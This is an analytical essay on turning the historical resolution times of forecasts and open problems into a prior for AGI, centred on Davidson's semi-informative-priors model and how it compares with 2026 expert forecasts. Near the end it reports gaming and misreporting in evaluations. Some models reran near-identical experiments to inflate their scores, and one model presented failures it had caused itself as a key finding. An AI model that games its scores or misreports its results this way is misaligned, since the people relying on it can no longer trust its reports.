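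A constant hazard rate can't produce such a plateau. If 30% of the 1992 list was still open after 17 years, the rate was about 7% per year. At that rate, only about 7% of the topics on the 1971 list would still be open after 38 years. This is much stronger evidence of a declining rate than the five-year comparison, provided the lists are comparable.

However, the lists are not very similar. The Institute for Future Engineering found that 24% of the topics on the first list had near-term forecasts, compared with under 2% on the fifth. Later lists also contained more topics about a technology coming into widespread use, which panels tend to mark as partly realized because such claims are hard to settle. About 20 years after each survey, the share of assessed topics marked fully realized was 28% for the first and 10% for the fifth, while the share marked partly realized rose from 36% to 58%.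 If panels have become more willing to mark topics as partly realized, newer lists will look more successful than they should, and this alone could create part of the plateau.

The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) covers a later round of scoring. Of its 1,596 topics, 1,065 came from the seventh survey, 384 appeared only in the sixth and 147 were left over from the fifth. Again, about 70% had come at least partly true. Comparing this pooled figure with the earlier 70% can't give a hazard rate, because from the fifth survey, the pool includes only the failures.

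Yokoo's list of reasons for failure also shows that individual hazard rates can change. Technical problems were the most common reason overall, but on the fourth and fifth lists, a rival technology had overtaken about 30% of the topics that failed. One was a worldwide ISDN telephone network, forecast for 2004, which lost its purpose as the internet spread. Its hazard rate presumably fell for a reason unrelated to sorting. By contrast, preventing cancer metastasis is still a major aim of medicine, and the experts have moved its expected date later in survey after survey.

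Some technologies, however, arrived suddenly. The experts in the sixth survey expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015, but researchers announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how Richard Albright asked eight experts to grade the forecasts on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" About 45 of the 100 received an average grade of at least "Okay", which counted as a success.

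If those 45 successes came at a constant hazard rate, the rate was 1.8% per year. Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90% to 95% of the innovations to arrive by 2000, which would require a rate of 7% to 9% per year. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, but notes that many of the items were ambiguous and that nobody asked other experts at the time for a baseline.

The results here also depend considerably on who does the grading. The futurist Andy Hines graded the same list and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% had come close. Counting the near misses raises the hazard rate from 2.0% to 4.1%.

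*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. These figures correspond to hazard rates of about 5% a year for computers and communication and at most 2% for the other fields. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends in cost and capability that were already visible in 1967. If time were measured in computing power instead of years, those successes might look quite regular.

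With only one scoring date, the list can't show whether the hazard rate changed with age, but scoring it again in 2026 could. Of the 55 innovations that had not arrived by 2000, about 21 would have arrived by 2026 if the hazard rate were constant, and about 14 if it fell as 1/(40 + t) at age t, which also fits the 45 early successes. Chance would typically shift the count by about four, so the result would be suggestive if the new judges used Albright's standard.

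Older forecasts have the same limitation. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were in the process of doing so. Some predictions were over 80 years old by then and others under 40, so in principle one could sort them by age. But some were still "in process", which shows how hard it can be to define when a prediction has been fulfilled.

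### AI milestones

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI systems would reach 32 milestones. The median answers were 2024 for translating languages better than amateur human translators, 2026 for writing high-school essays, 2027 for driving a truck and 2053 for working as a surgeon. AI systems could write such essays by the end of 2022, at least three years before the median forecast.

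Calculating the share of milestones achieved by each date would require judging whether each of the 32 had been met, and the wording makes some hard to judge. One requires a system to beat the best Go players after practising on only as many games as they have played, so AlphaGo's victories don't count. Grace and colleagues have repeated the survey, reaching 2,778 researchers in 2023, but the new answers show how expectations changed, not how many milestones had been met.

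The milestones have one advantage for testing the Lindy view, which is that their ages varied in 2016. Researchers had been working on machine translation since the 1950s, while Angry Birds, the video game in another milestone, dated from 2009. Suppose half of the 32 milestones had been open for ten years and half for 60. Under the median Lindy rule, about eight of the newer milestones and two of the older ones would be reached over the next decade, while a constant hazard rate would give equal numbers. If the milestones were independent, chance would shift the gap by only two or three. But they were not independent, since large language models reached several of the old and new language milestones within a few years of each other.

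### A test that the Japanese lists could support

Most of these sources can't distinguish the Lindy view from a constant hazard rate. Davidson's examples and the invention lags include only successes. Boyle's wishes all have the same start date, and the famous prizes are too few. Kahn and Wiener's innovations were all scored on a single date.

The Japanese lists could provide a real test if one panel scored every topic on the first and fifth lists by the same rules and dated each success. Suppose the panel found that 30% of each list was still open in 2009, or 193 topics from 1971 and 345 from 1992. Under the median Lindy rule, 31% of these older topics and half of the newer ones would have come true by 2026, whereas under a constant hazard rate the two shares would be equal. Chance would typically shift the difference by four or five percentage points, so a gap of 19 would be easy to see.

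The panel would also have to compare topics with similar original forecasts, because the later list contains fewer easy ones. It would need a separate category for topics that a rival technology had overtaken. Keeping these topics in the count would show how often old goals are eventually reached. To see whether the goals that people still pursue get harder to reach with age, the panel would stop counting each overtaken topic from the date it became obsolete.

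## How have resolution times been turned into a prior for AGI?

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the most detailed attempt to base an AGI forecast on how long hard problems take. Davidson put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. This estimate depends far more on how hard AGI seemed at the outset than on whether its hazard rate falls the longer it goes unachieved.

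Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which is usually taken as the start of AI research. Each year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much computation they use and whether they have built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what chance this person should give to AGI in 2021. He meant the answer as a starting point for forecasters to adjust using what the isolated person doesn't know.

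### Why Laplace's rule is too optimistic

Applied to 64 yearly failures from 1956 to 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, of AGI in the next 16 years. Davidson rejected this because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research in 1956 and a 91% chance within ten years, and ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The ten-year figure also depends on trial length, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with monthly ones.

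Sixty-four years of failure reduce this optimism but don't remove it. Under Laplace's rule, those failures are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year, whereas a sensible person would have doubted it before any of them. Davidson makes the same point about a building that has been standing for a month. The Lindy forecast is that it will stand for about another month, but the forecaster knew before it was built that most buildings last much longer than that.

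Davidson notes that Fallenstein and Mennen had earlier applied this kind of reasoning to AGI, using Laplace's rule to argue for what is in effect the median Lindy rule.

### The model and its four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's assumption that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, but changed the starting estimate. Laplace's estimate after n failures, 1/(n+2), is the share of successes when one imaginary success and one imaginary failure are added to the real trials. Davidson imagines many more failures. With one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures, the chance of success on the first trial is 1/300, and each real failure adds one to the denominator.

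The model has four inputs:

- The *first-trial probability*, 1/N, is the chance of success on the first trial.
- The number of *virtual successes*, v, determines how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. Laplace's rule uses one.
- The start date determines which years count as failures.
- The definition of a trial sets the clock, which can run on calendar years, research effort or computation.

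With one virtual success, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N+n). By the same cancellation as for Laplace's rule, the chance of success within m more trials is

**m / (N + n + m − 1)**

When N is 2, the formula reduces to Laplace's rule. Before any trials (n = 0), it reaches 50% when m is N−1, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a median resolution time of 299 years. The formula gives the same survival shares as the gamma mixture with α = 1 and β = N−1 years.

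More generally, with v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N+n/v), and v plays the role of α. One virtual success therefore eventually leads to the median Lindy rule and two lead to the mean version, while a very large number gives a constant hazard rate. A good test of the Lindy view on comparable goals would be evidence about what v should be.

Davidson instead chose v by asking which updates looked reasonable. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and researchers fail for 50 years, v = 0.1 lowers the yearly chance to 1/600. He thought this change was far too large, because 50 failures are not very surprising when the yearly chance starts at 1/100. With v = 10, the chance is still 1/110 after 100 years of failure, a change he thought too small. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1 and used 1 for most of his calculations.

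### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Nobody can observe the first-trial probability for AGI directly, so Davidson estimated it from *reference classes*, groups of past or present efforts that resemble AGI in some way. He usually started with a chance of success over several decades and worked backwards. If the chance of success within T years is c, the formula above gives N = T/c − T + 1. For example, a 25% chance within a century gives N = 301.

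| Reference class | First-trial probability | Basis | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3,000; 1/300 (conservative); 1/50 (optimistic) | more than 3% within 100 years; 25% within 100 years; 50% within 50 years | most |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 | ten such technologies, with fewer than 0.5 (or 0.25) expected to succeed per decade | weakly |
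| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | two such developments in history, with the yearly chance proportional to technological progress | somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | AI Impacts' estimate of the hazard rate | least |

Davidson chose a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 and a central value of 1/300, "perhaps higher". He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction.

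The conjectures have the best data of the four classes, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. His model based on these conjectures would also underestimate how quickly mathematicians solved them. With a first-trial probability of 1/170, the model has a falling hazard rate and a median of 169 years, compared with AI Impacts' half-life of 117 years. A first-trial probability of about 1/118 would match that half-life.

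The bound of 1/100 for the second class also assumes that researchers have already failed for a long time. Ten technologies that each had a 1/100 chance per year would produce about one success per decade, not half of one. About a century of failure on each technology would halve the yearly chance and so give the lower figure.

Davidson's reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. The lists in the previous section show how much the choice could matter. The Japanese experts' 1971 topics, of which 53% came at least partly true within 20 years, would give a first-trial probability of about 1/19, and Kahn and Wiener's innovations would give 1/41. Boyle's wishes would give 1/690 if eight of the 24 have come true and about 1/170 if 16 have. Most of the Japanese topics were much less ambitious than AGI,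 and some of Boyle's wishes were arguably more ambitious, but nobody has a scale for comparing them.

### Counting researchers and computation instead of years

To allow for growth in the field, Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI.

Davidson used percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required. If each researcher-year had the same unknown chance of success while the field grew exponentially, almost all the probability would fall within a period of about 20 years, and he saw no reason to be that confident about the date.

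He also derived the percentage rule from a standard economic model of research. In this model, technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of researchers multiplied by A^φ, where A is the level of technology and φ is less than 1. Over time, this makes A proportional to total researcher-years raised to the power 1/(1−φ). If φ is 0.5, a 1% increase in researcher-years always raises A by about 2%. So if every 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, every 1% increase in researcher-years also has a constant chance of producing it.

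Davidson then set the first-trial probability for the new clock. He assumed that his calendar-year figure suited a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research from 1930 to 2014. Judging by publication counts, AI research had been growing at about 11%, so each year contains roughly two and a half times as many trials. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 ordinary years of research, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. With N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(300 + 159 + 39), or 8%, compared with 4.2% on the calendar clock. The forecast less than doubles because faster growth adds past failures as well as future trials.

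In the third definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. In one of his methods, Davidson treated one doubling of total research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. He used an OpenAI study which found that, over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a fixed score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44, equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of computation. Total researcher-years doubled about once in that period. The method gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the most expensive system by then used $100 million of computation, and 13% if it used $100 billion.

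His other methods used biology. One assumed an even chance of AGI by the time developers used as much computation as a human brain performs in its first 30 years, which he put at 10^24 operations. Another assumed an even chance by the time they used as much as all animal nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10^41 operations. It began counting only at 10^21 operations, roughly what a human brain performs in two weeks. With the two spending forecasts weighted equally, the first method gave a probability of 12% and the second about 17%.

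Davidson also considered a distribution in which the hazard rate rises. It gives an 80% chance that the computation required for AGI lies between 10^21 and 10^41 operations, spread evenly over the 20 factors of ten, so each starts with a 4% chance. By 2020 developers had passed nearly three of them without success, which raised the chance for each of the rest to about 4.5%. Passing another 3.3 by 2036 would give a 15% chance of AGI, and passing 6.3 would give 28%. Each failure raises the chance of success at the next step because the forecaster thinks success is likely by some point, an effect that no choice of virtual successes can reproduce.

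The table below shows his estimated chance of AGI by the end of 2036 for each clock. The last column combines a high first-trial probability with a start date around 2000.

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall estimate, Davidson initially gave each clock a weight of 30% and assigned the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of each version of the model according to the probability it had assigned to AGI before 2020. For example, two versions with equal initial weights and first-trial probabilities of 1/10 and 1/100 would have ended with weights of 17% and 83%. The resulting probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

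### The calculation at the end of 2026

If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 yearly failures since 1956. The table shows the chance of AGI in the following ten years, assuming one virtual success, and what that chance would be if the hazard rate had stayed at its starting value.

| First-trial probability | Chance in 2027 after updating | Ten years, after updating | Ten years, constant hazard rate |
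|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% | 9.6% |
| 1/50 | 0.83% | 7.8% | 18.3% |
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1.4% | 12.3% | 99.9% |

Within Davidson's preferred range, the choice of first-trial probability changes the ten-year forecast by a factor of six. Assuming a declining hazard rate instead of a constant one changes it by a factor of at most 1.7, and by 1.2 at his central value. Using half a virtual success, which makes the estimate fall faster, would lower the central forecast from 2.6% to 2.2%. Going from a constant hazard rate to a strong Lindy pattern therefore changes the forecast by about one percentage point.

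This is because 70 years is short compared with 300. For someone who gave AGI a 1/50 chance per year, whether that chance declines matters more than most other choices. With a very high first-trial probability, the forecast depends almost entirely on the failures and approaches the median Lindy rule's 12.5%. That is effectively a ceiling on the ten-year forecast with one virtual success and a calendar clock starting in 1956.

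The decline in the hazard rate also matters more over longer periods. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI within the next century is 37% after updating and 63% at a constant hazard rate. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the figures are 21% and 28%.

Davidson thought 70 years of failed attempts were a weak argument that AGI is very unlikely to arrive soon. In his model, a forecast of around 1% by 2036 comes mainly from believing in 1956 that AGI would take many centuries, and the failures since then strengthen that belief very little. They lower the forecast more for someone who started out optimistic.

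The forecast for 2036 has also fallen because there is less time left. For calendar years with one virtual success, the denominator N + n + m − 1 stays the same as each year moves from the future to the past, so the forecast falls in proportion to the years left. The central forecast was 4.2% at the end of 2020, with 16 years left, and is 2.6% at the end of 2026, with ten left. Davidson calculated in advance that his overall estimate would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if there were no AGI by 2025. That drop is steeper than losing five of 16 years would cause by itself, probably in part because the versions of the model that predicted AGI soonest lose weight.

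### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

The chance of building AGI in 1957 was practically zero because the field had barely begun, yet in Davidson's model no later year is more likely to produce AGI than the first. The model also treats research as a series of independent draws, although research builds on earlier work. Davidson accepted that the draws are unrealistic, but replied that he chose N by considering the chance of success over 50 or 100 years, so the first-year figure only describes a curve. A forecaster who switched from yearly to monthly trials would choose a smaller first-trial probability to keep the chance over those decades the same, and the forecast would hardly change.

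To check how much the early years mattered, he modelled AGI as several achievements that researchers must all complete. With two achievements, each has a first-trial probability of 1/100, which again gives about a 25% chance of completing both within a century. The yearly chance of finishing both is tiny at first, then rises and later declines slowly. As of 2020, the forecast chance of AGI by 2036 was 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with 100, compared with 4.2% for the basic model. Requiring researchers to complete the achievements in order gave similar results after about 50 years.

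This reply works only because Davidson's imaginary forecaster knows nothing about the state of AI, including how many achievements remain. Suppose instead that each achievement follows Laplace's rule from 1956. A forecaster who knew that exactly one was unfinished in 2020 would then give AGI a 20% chance by 2036. The chance would be 4% with two unfinished and 0.8% with three. These figures assume that progress on one achievement is no evidence about progress on the others. Davidson considered that aggressive, but the figures still show how much the forecast can depend on the number remaining. He expected other reasonable distributions to change his results by less than a factor of two, but acknowledged that his argument for this was not conclusive.

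### When did the attempt begin?

One could count the years AGI has been an open problem from 1945, when engineers built the first digital computer, or from around 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy roughly as much computing power as a human brain has. One could also go back to 1650, when philosophers were trying to represent reasoning with symbols, or even to 5000 BC, on the view that people have always tried to automate their work.

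Counting every year since 5000 BC as an equal trial would lower the forecast probability of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, whatever the first-trial probability. Davidson thought this gave too much weight to the failure to develop AGI in ancient times, because technology advanced slowly then. He tried weighting each year by world population, world economic growth or growth in French income per person, which roughly measures technological progress. Under these weightings, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 modern years.

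With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast chance of AGI in the ten years after the end of 2026 is 3.0% counting from 2000, 2.6% counting from 1956, and between 1.7% and 1.9% counting from 5000 BC with weighted years. The start date therefore affects this forecast less than the first-trial probability does. The start date matters more with a first-trial probability of 1/50, where moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the forecast from 7.8% to 11.8%.

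Davidson also pointed out that the start date and the first-trial probability are partly interchangeable. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 139 failures before 1956 give the same forecasts as starting in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/239. This makes the start date less arbitrary than it looks, because a forecaster can always start in 1956 and include any earlier failures in N. But it moves the arbitrariness to the first-trial probability, which is the input that matters most.

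### What if AGI is impossible?

The basic model implies that researchers will eventually build AGI if they keep trying. Davidson instead assigned some initial probability to AGI being impossible. That probability rises with each failure, and it rises fastest for a forecaster who expected quick success. The next table extends his calculation to the end of 2026, using an initial probability of 20%.

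| First-trial probability, if AGI is possible | Chance that AGI is impossible, end of 2026 | Ten-year forecast | Ten-year forecast without this possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 21% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 1/300 | 24% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 1/100 | 30% | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/50 | 38% | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| 1/10 | 69% | 3.5% | 11.2% |
| 1/2 | 95% | 0.7% | 12.3% |

A higher first-trial probability now raises the forecast only up to a point. Someone who began with Laplace's 50% would by now have concluded that AGI is almost certainly impossible, and would give it the same ten-year chance as someone who began with 1/1,000. Davidson found such large updates implausible and took them as a strong reason to reject first-trial probabilities above 1/20. He also thought the initial weight on impossibility should be modest, because most experts consider AGI feasible and human brains show that general intelligence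 can exist.

At his central value, allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible lowers the ten-year forecast by about a quarter. A declining hazard rate has a similar effect, and the two are closely related because an impossible goal has a hazard rate of zero.

### Later uses

Forecasters have mostly adopted the model unchanged. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains it with diagrams and gives its central forecast as a 10% chance of AGI by about 2044, with a median date beyond 2100. But the explainer misstates Davidson's best guess for the key input, the first-trial probability, as 4%. His best guess was 1/300, and 4% is his forecast for AGI by 2036 when each trial is a calendar year. A first-trial probability of 4% would give about a 15% chance by 2036.

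In January 2023, Epoch AI reviewed AI forecasts and rated Davidson's model the best of those that rely on outside comparisons. Such models generally predicted later dates than models of AI development itself, one of which had a median of 2052.

Sevilla and Erdil's unit-free version of Laplace's rule corrects only one of the two faults that Davidson found. One year into the search for AGI, it would still have given a 50% chance of success in the following year. Davidson's remedy corrects both faults, but it requires an input that someone has to estimate from other problems.

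## How far do these data transfer to AGI?

Records of other problems can give a forecaster a starting probability for AGI, but that probability could easily be several times too high or too low. These records are a weaker guide to the chance of AGI today, because most of the effort to build it is recent and forecasters can observe progress toward it. In 2026, typical expert forecasts were about six times as high as Davidson's central prior.

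### The case for transfer

The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop was based on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Davidson notes that AGI has been one of the field's central aims ever since. AGI is like a famous conjecture or a topic on the Japanese lists in that specialists took the goal seriously and then failed to reach it for decades.

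Forecasters who don't use such comparisons have to judge directly how far researchers have come since 1956, or which steps remain, and these judgments can change quickly. Only one of the forecasters tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) moved their AGI forecast earlier during 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 did. This reversal may have been a reasonable response to new models, but forecasters can check such shifts against a base rate.

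Base rates also rule out some extreme initial estimates. Nearly all the hazard rates in the earlier sections, from Boyle's wishes to Thurston's questions, lie between about 0.1% and 8% per year. Someone in 1956 who put the yearly chance of achieving AGI at 50%, or at one in a million, would have needed a good reason to think AGI was so unlike other goals.

Bergal makes the narrower claim that if open theoretical problems in AI resemble mathematical ones, data on how long conjectures stay open may help to forecast how long the AI problems will last. To apply this to AGI, a forecaster also has to know how many such problems must be solved first. If the half-life is 117 years, researchers have about a 6% chance of solving one remaining problem within ten years, but about a 0.3% chance of solving both of two independent ones. The half-life is irrelevant if engineers can build AGI without solving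 any of these problems, as they built large language models without a full theory of why the models work.

### AGI is a single case

A hazard rate estimated from a list of goals describes how often people reach those goals, but AGI is only one goal. It could resemble Thurston's questions, most of which mathematicians answered within 30 years, or Landau's, all of which were still open after a century. Not knowing which it resembles makes the forecast less certain without raising or lowering it.

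It also makes the prior hard to test. Suppose one forecaster uses Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300 and gives AGI a 1.1% chance of arriving between 2027 and 2030, while another uses Laplace's rule and gives it 5.3%. AGI arriving in that period would be fairly good evidence for the second forecaster, but its not arriving would be negligible evidence for the first, because both thought it very likely that AGI wouldn't arrive by then.

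There may also be a selection effect, because people mostly ask when a goal will be reached if it already looks close. The average for all ambitious goals may therefore be too low a prior for AGI. But a forecaster who raises the prior for this reason has already used the impressive AI systems that prompted the question, and would count them twice by updating on them again.

### Most of the effort is recent

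Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If growth had always been that fast, 60% of all the capacity ever added would date from the past year. The 70 years of failure since 1956 therefore include very little effort on today's scale, which makes them weaker evidence that AGI is hard.

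Growth on this scale raises the forecast on any clock that counts effort, as long as it continues, but the size of the increase depends on the clock. Under the median Lindy rule with total computation as the clock, 2.5-fold growth would imply a 60% chance of AGI every year. The chance of no AGI in 2024, 2025 or 2026 would then have been only 6%, which is a good reason to distrust that version. Davidson's percentage clock is more cautious because it treats each 1% increase as a trial with a small chance of success. A 2.5-fold increase counts as 92 trials, compared with about ten for a year in which researcher-years grow by 11%.

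AI may also speed up its own development, which few of the technologies in the historical records could do. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) mentions a study by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR that suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If each coming year counted as two, Davidson's central forecast for the ten years after 2026 would rise from 2.6% to 5.1%.

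### Progress before the goal

A conjecture may show little progress until someone solves it, as with the ten problems OpenAI settled in August. The age of such a problem may be much of the evidence a forecaster has.

For AGI, forecasters can measure what AI systems do at each stage. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Newsroom America reports that METR's original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months.

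Progress on this measure has been faster than many experts expected. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert also gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. If task length doubled every four months from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours by about the end of October 2026.

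The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Systematic errors in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, a shift of that size would move a predicted date by only about five months.

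A larger problem is that benchmark tasks may not represent real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extrapolations from benchmarks overstate the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% success by a factor of 33 inside OpenAI and 41 inside Google. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of five doublings, or about 20 months. But Naam also finds that this length grew much more slowly inside OpenAI between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If so, the delay is getting longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

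It is also harder to agree on when someone has built AGI than on when someone has proved a theorem. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and judges that Anthropic's newest model is "almost" there. Davidson's definition covers virtually any cognitive task and limits the cost, so the same model is further from meeting it. A looser definition gives an earlier forecast date, so a forecaster has to choose a definition before comparing the prior with anything else.

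### What the surge in proofs adds

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. By the end of November 2026, AI systems had helped to settle three: the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. An OpenAI system produced the Yang–Mills proof, and *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version.

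A prior based only on age couldn't have predicted this, because a problem's age doesn't change when a better tool appears. The experts could see how fast AI was improving, but their 60% forecast still implies only about a 6% chance per year, if that chance was constant until 2040. One fast success doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but it suggests that people can observe progress and still not foresee a jump.

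AGI's hazard rate could jump in the same way. Suppose it is 0.27% per year, with a 2% chance each year that a new method permanently raises it to 10%. The chance of AGI within ten years is then about 10%, compared with 2.7% if no jump were possible. The 2% is only an illustration, since mathematics has probably had just one jump this large in the period the historical studies cover. Base rates for technologies already include some past jumps, so adding a separate allowance for jumps could count them twice.

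### From proofs to open-ended work

The tools that raised hazard rates in mathematics may have done less for AGI, which includes work that nobody can check automatically. A proof checker makes trial and error practical. If a model has a 3% chance of proving a conjecture on each independent attempt, 100 attempts give it a 95% chance, and the checker can pick out the correct proof. If the model writes 100 research plans instead, somebody has to judge them. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, is also harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

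In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents. According to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Both of the agents' runs ended with more than half the budget for AI model calls unspent.

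In a test closer to AI research itself, Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Adjusted for running time, the better result achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments to raise their scores by chance. Newer models that had probably memorised the paper still failed to match it, so a shortage of ideas was not the only obstacle.

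Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models met, on average, 65% of the criteria for an employee's work. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, though two of them led Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

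But performance on open-ended work is improving too. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in the November test, 17 points above October's leaders, although the tasks may not have been identical. Hong and colleagues had already removed one chart-making task because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, despite the poor results in their own test. Many of the new proofs also came from general-purpose models, which matters because a gain in a system built only for mathematics would have little bearing on AGI.

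On balance, the proofs are weak evidence about how soon AI will master open-ended work, and a forecast based only on mathematics would probably put AGI too early. The direct tests are more relevant. They suggest a lower starting point but fast improvement, which a forecaster who looked only at the November failures would miss.

### The prior and current forecasts

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' chances by each date by 80% gives rough overall probabilities to compare with the prior. The last three columns are based on calendar years from 1956, one virtual success and no AGI by the end of 2026.

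| AGI by the end of | Median expert | First-trial probability 1/300 | First-trial probability 1/100 | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 3.4% | 7.1% | 15% |
| 2050 | 40% | 6.1% | 12% | 25% |
| 2065 | 60% | 9.6% | 19% | 35% |
| 2099 | 80% | 17% | 30% | 51% |

The experts' figures are higher than even those from Laplace's rule. Part of the gap comes from counting calendar years rather than computation, since Davidson's estimates were several times higher when based on computation. Most of the rest presumably comes from what the experts know about AI systems.

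Differences in definition are unlikely to explain much of the gap, because they tend to offset each other. The institute's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much as human labour, whereas Davidson's may cost no more than a human, so the institute's version is easier to reach. But the institute's question also requires the system to be commercially available and a majority of the panel to agree that AGI exists, which could happen years after someone builds it.

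Comparisons among individual forecasters have the same difficulty. FutureSearch, which published the tracker of changing forecasts, uses a shared definition based on the automation of most purely cognitive labour, but concedes that this definition only loosely fits what some of the people tracked were forecasting.

### Combining elapsed time with observed progress

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update the prior on observed progress, by converting the prior probability into odds and multiplying them by a *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is the probability of the observed progress if AGI will arrive within the period, divided by the probability of that progress if AGI won't. Here are the results for the ten years after 2026.

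| Likelihood ratio | First-trial probability 1/1,000 | First-trial probability 1/300 | First-trial probability 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 0.9% | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 10 | 9% | 21% | 37% |
| 30 | 22% | 45% | 64% |

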